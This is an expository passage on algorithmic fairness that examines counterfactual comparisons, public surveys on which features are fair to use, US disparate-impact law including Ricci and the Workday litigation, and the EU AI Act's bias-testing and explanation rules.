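Cara's case was described on the assumption that she would have got the loan "as a man", with everything else about her unchanged. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann question whether such comparisons make sense. Many researchers draw diagrams in which sex is a separate trait that causes others, such as occupation or career breaks, and then ask what would happen if only sex changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what being a woman means in a particular society, so a trait separated from them would not be the one that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

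Suppose Cara spent three years out of work, at home with her children. Her male counterpart could be a man with the same employment gap, whom a loan officer might view quite differently, or a man with no gap, because men in her position rarely take one. No statistical method can determine which man is the right comparison. Popoola and Sheppard faced the same difficulty when deciding whether to match men and women by education.

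Paired tests are still useful despite this objection. Changing the name on a résumé reveals how an employer responds to that name, and an employer who rejects "Tamika" but accepts "Todd" should have to explain why. But such a test covers only what the researchers chose to change. Deciding whether an employer may count a career gap against someone requires a view about what employers owe to people who raise children. An engineer who removes a "gender direction" from a model but leaves its use of career gaps unchanged has taken a position on that question, perhaps without noticing.

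### Which features do people think are fair?

Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues have tried to answer such questions by asking the public. One of their 2018 papers, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, defines a model's procedural fairness as the share of people who think every feature it uses is fair to use. If 90 out of 100 people accept the use of income and 60 accept postcode, but only 55 accept both, a model that uses both scores 55%. People could also change their answer after learning that a feature made the model more accurate or increased the disparity between groups.

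*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, also from 2018, surveyed 576 people about the kinds of information COMPAS uses. It asked about eight properties of each kind, including whether it was relevant and reliable, whether it invaded privacy, whether the defendant had any choice about it and whether using it could create a vicious circle. A person's answers predicted with more than 85% accuracy whether that person would call the information fair to use.

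Discrimination was therefore only one of several concerns. Someone might object to a question about a defendant's friends because the defendant can't control what they do, even if the answers were equally common in every racial group. Comparing outputs between groups would never reveal this objection. But the surveys also found considerable disagreement, so requiring everyone to accept every feature could leave a model with almost no features to use. The surveys also record opinions, and a majority can be wrong about what is fair to a minority.

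### Treatment and impact in American law

American employment law has one rule about reasons and another about results, both in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The rule about reasons prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. The rule about results prohibits disparate impact, which means using a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification.

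If the bank's points system chose employees instead of borrowers, Cara could sue for disparate treatment and seek the job or compensation. Nadia could also win. Since 1991, an employer has broken the law if sex was a motivating factor in rejecting her, even if it had other reasons. But if the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, it doesn't have to hire her or pay damages. The court can only declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop and make it pay her legal fees. Ruth, who got what she applied for, would probably have no claim. The law recognises a wrong to Nadia that caused her no loss, as Eidelson might, but compensates only people whom the bias harmed. Under federal age discrimination law, by contrast, workers must prove that they would have been treated differently but for their age, as the Supreme Court held in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009).

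The rule about results dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had a significant connection to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers more often. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that good intentions did not save the requirements. Congress added the rule to Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memorandum from the office that advises the US government on the law, sets out the three steps of such a case:

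1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 provide the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate raises suspicion if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the rule had applied to Barcelona's job agency, the agency's shortlists for full-time jobs would have raised suspicion, because women's selection rate was only 76% of men's. Its shortlists for jobs paying over €24,000 would have passed, at 83%. The rule is only a guide, because one hire can change the result in a small sample. An employer that hires three of ten men and two of ten women has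 a ratio of 67%, but hiring one more woman would close the gap. In a large sample, a ratio above 80% can still be too low to be explained by chance.

The four-fifths rule is a relaxed form of demographic parity, so it ignores differences in qualifications. Those differences matter at the second step, where an employer can justify unequal results. The law therefore allows unequal results only if the employer has good reasons for them.

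Machine learning could make the third step much more important. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but differ in their disparities. They want the law to make companies search for the less discriminatory ones, because applicants lack the data and access to do so. Some of these alternatives will be slightly less accurate, as when preferential sampling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points in Kamiran and Calders's test on the census data. A court would have to decide whether such a model is still equally effective.

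### When equalising results is itself unlawful

A bank can achieve equal opportunity by using a lower threshold for one group, but an employer that set different thresholds by race or sex would probably break the law. The 1991 ban on race-norming also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lenders face a similar problem because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars them from discriminating by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction.

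The Supreme Court went further in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. Of the white candidates, 25 of 43 passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The Black pass rate was 54% of the white rate. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city threw out the results of this exam and a similar one for captains. Firefighters who had done well, most of them white, then sued for disparate treatment.

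The Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that the city had acted because of race, which was unlawful unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or it had refused an equally good alternative. The Court found no strong evidence of either.

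An employer whose model fails the four-fifths rule therefore can't simply change the decisions until it passes. But the Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of all races. Legal scholars such as Pauline Kim argue that this allows employers to correct a model during development, for instance by choosing better data or a better target, because no applicant has yet earned a result that the employer could take away.

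If they are right, the methods that perform best also carry the most legal risk. Group thresholds did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests, but they openly hold each group to a different standard. Reweighing uses group membership only in the training data and applies the same rule to every applicant. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether this difference is enough to make reweighing lawful.

### The US government turns against disparate impact

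In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" (Clark Hill, *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines*, 2026). Its aim is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). It directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, to stop relying on the theory. An executive order can't repeal a statute, though it can change what federal agencies enforce.

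The memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, dated 9 June 2026, therefore offers a new reading of the statute. The office argues that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. It would change each step of a case:

- An applicant would have to show, from the start, that the practice itself caused the disparity, not other practices or outside circumstances.
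- An employer would need to show only that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and other selection procedures are related to the job.
- An applicant would have to prove that an alternative works just as well, including on cost. If this is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

On this reading, disparate impact is only a way to detect practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. Hellman similarly treats unequal error ratios as a sign of unfairness, but the office demands far stronger evidence and considers only intentional discrimination wrong.

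This fits machine learning poorly. A hiring model trained on skewed ratings can learn to mark down women without anyone intending it. Under the traditional reading, the employer would have to show that the model's selections were actually related to the job, but under the office's reading, a plausible connection would be enough. The model with a 1.8-point loss of accuracy would probably not count as an alternative either.

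The memorandum could also threaten corrections made during development. The office states that even neutral-looking actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. An applicant could argue that reweighing the training data to equalise selection rates has that purpose. An employer that changed the target because the old one was inaccurate would be in a stronger position, since it could point to a reason unrelated to race.

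Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that former EEOC leaders published on 1 July. They point out that Title VII has always prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive. They also object that the office relied heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and gave no evidence that the usual reading pushes employers into decisions based on race. *Ricci* itself is some evidence that it does, since New Haven made such a decision in response to a disparity. But the case also shows that courts can already stop such decisions without narrowing disparate impact. The former officials add that the disparate-impact rule is one of the few that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers.

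The memorandum does not bind courts, and applicants can still sue under Title VII and state laws. It also does not cover age discrimination law. Its immediate effect may be on testing for bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that it complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep checking their hiring for unintentional bias. An employer needs these checks to discover a problem, but may worry that its race statistics will become evidence in a lawsuit like *Ricci*.

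### Mobley v. Workday

Private applicants brought the leading American case on hiring algorithms. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that Workday's software unlawfully screened him out of more than 100 jobs. Workday's liability was in doubt because it does not employ the people its customers hire. In July 2024, a federal court in California held that Mobley had plausibly described Workday as an agent of the employers, because they delegated part of their hiring to its software (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

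Judge Rita Lin's order of 22 June 2026 extended the case under California law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she allowed claims against Workday for designing and running the tools from its California headquarters, even on behalf of applicants who live elsewhere. Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. She also let one applicant argue that the software uses proxies for disability, such as employment gaps that look like medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the applicants had not asked permission to add it, and she did not decide whether such bias exists.

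All these rulings concern what the applicants may try to prove. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the other proposed groups could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Workday's customers choose whether to switch those features on, and their staff decide whom to reject.

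Workday also says that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications end that way. A better test would check whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, at the 112 employers than at the others. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained don't include it. Even the simplest output test requires knowing which group each person belongs to. The judge is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

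### Bias and explanation in the EU AI Act

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct discrimination (treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic) and indirect discrimination (applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage). An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is much harder to defend, even when it rests on accurate statistics. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting different premiums for men and women, even though their average risks differ.

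The EU AI Act classes AI systems for hiring, credit assessment and certain other uses as high-risk, and requires their providers to look for, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It doesn't specify a fairness measure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

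The delay will last longer for many systems. A credit model already in use before December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. That deadline would have applied to Amsterdam's welfare model if the city had kept it.

Article 4a of the EU AI Act, a new provision that already applies, addresses the kind of data gap that has hampered the case against Workday. European privacy law restricts the use of information about race, health, religion and sexual orientation, so companies often can't check their results for these groups. Article 4a allows them to process such information where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the information, not share it, and delete it once they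 have corrected the bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, the provision permits testing but doesn't require it. In effect, the EU has made it easier to compare results between groups at a time when the US government has made such comparisons legally riskier for employers.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly and adversely affects them. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation did not postpone it. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

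People who are refused credit may already have a similar right under the EU's data protection law. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data.

Neither right would necessarily help Cara. The bank could truthfully tell her that the main elements of the decision were her income and credit history, since 5 points out of 57 might not count as a main element. To learn that her sex had made the difference, she would need to know what score a man with the same record would have received.
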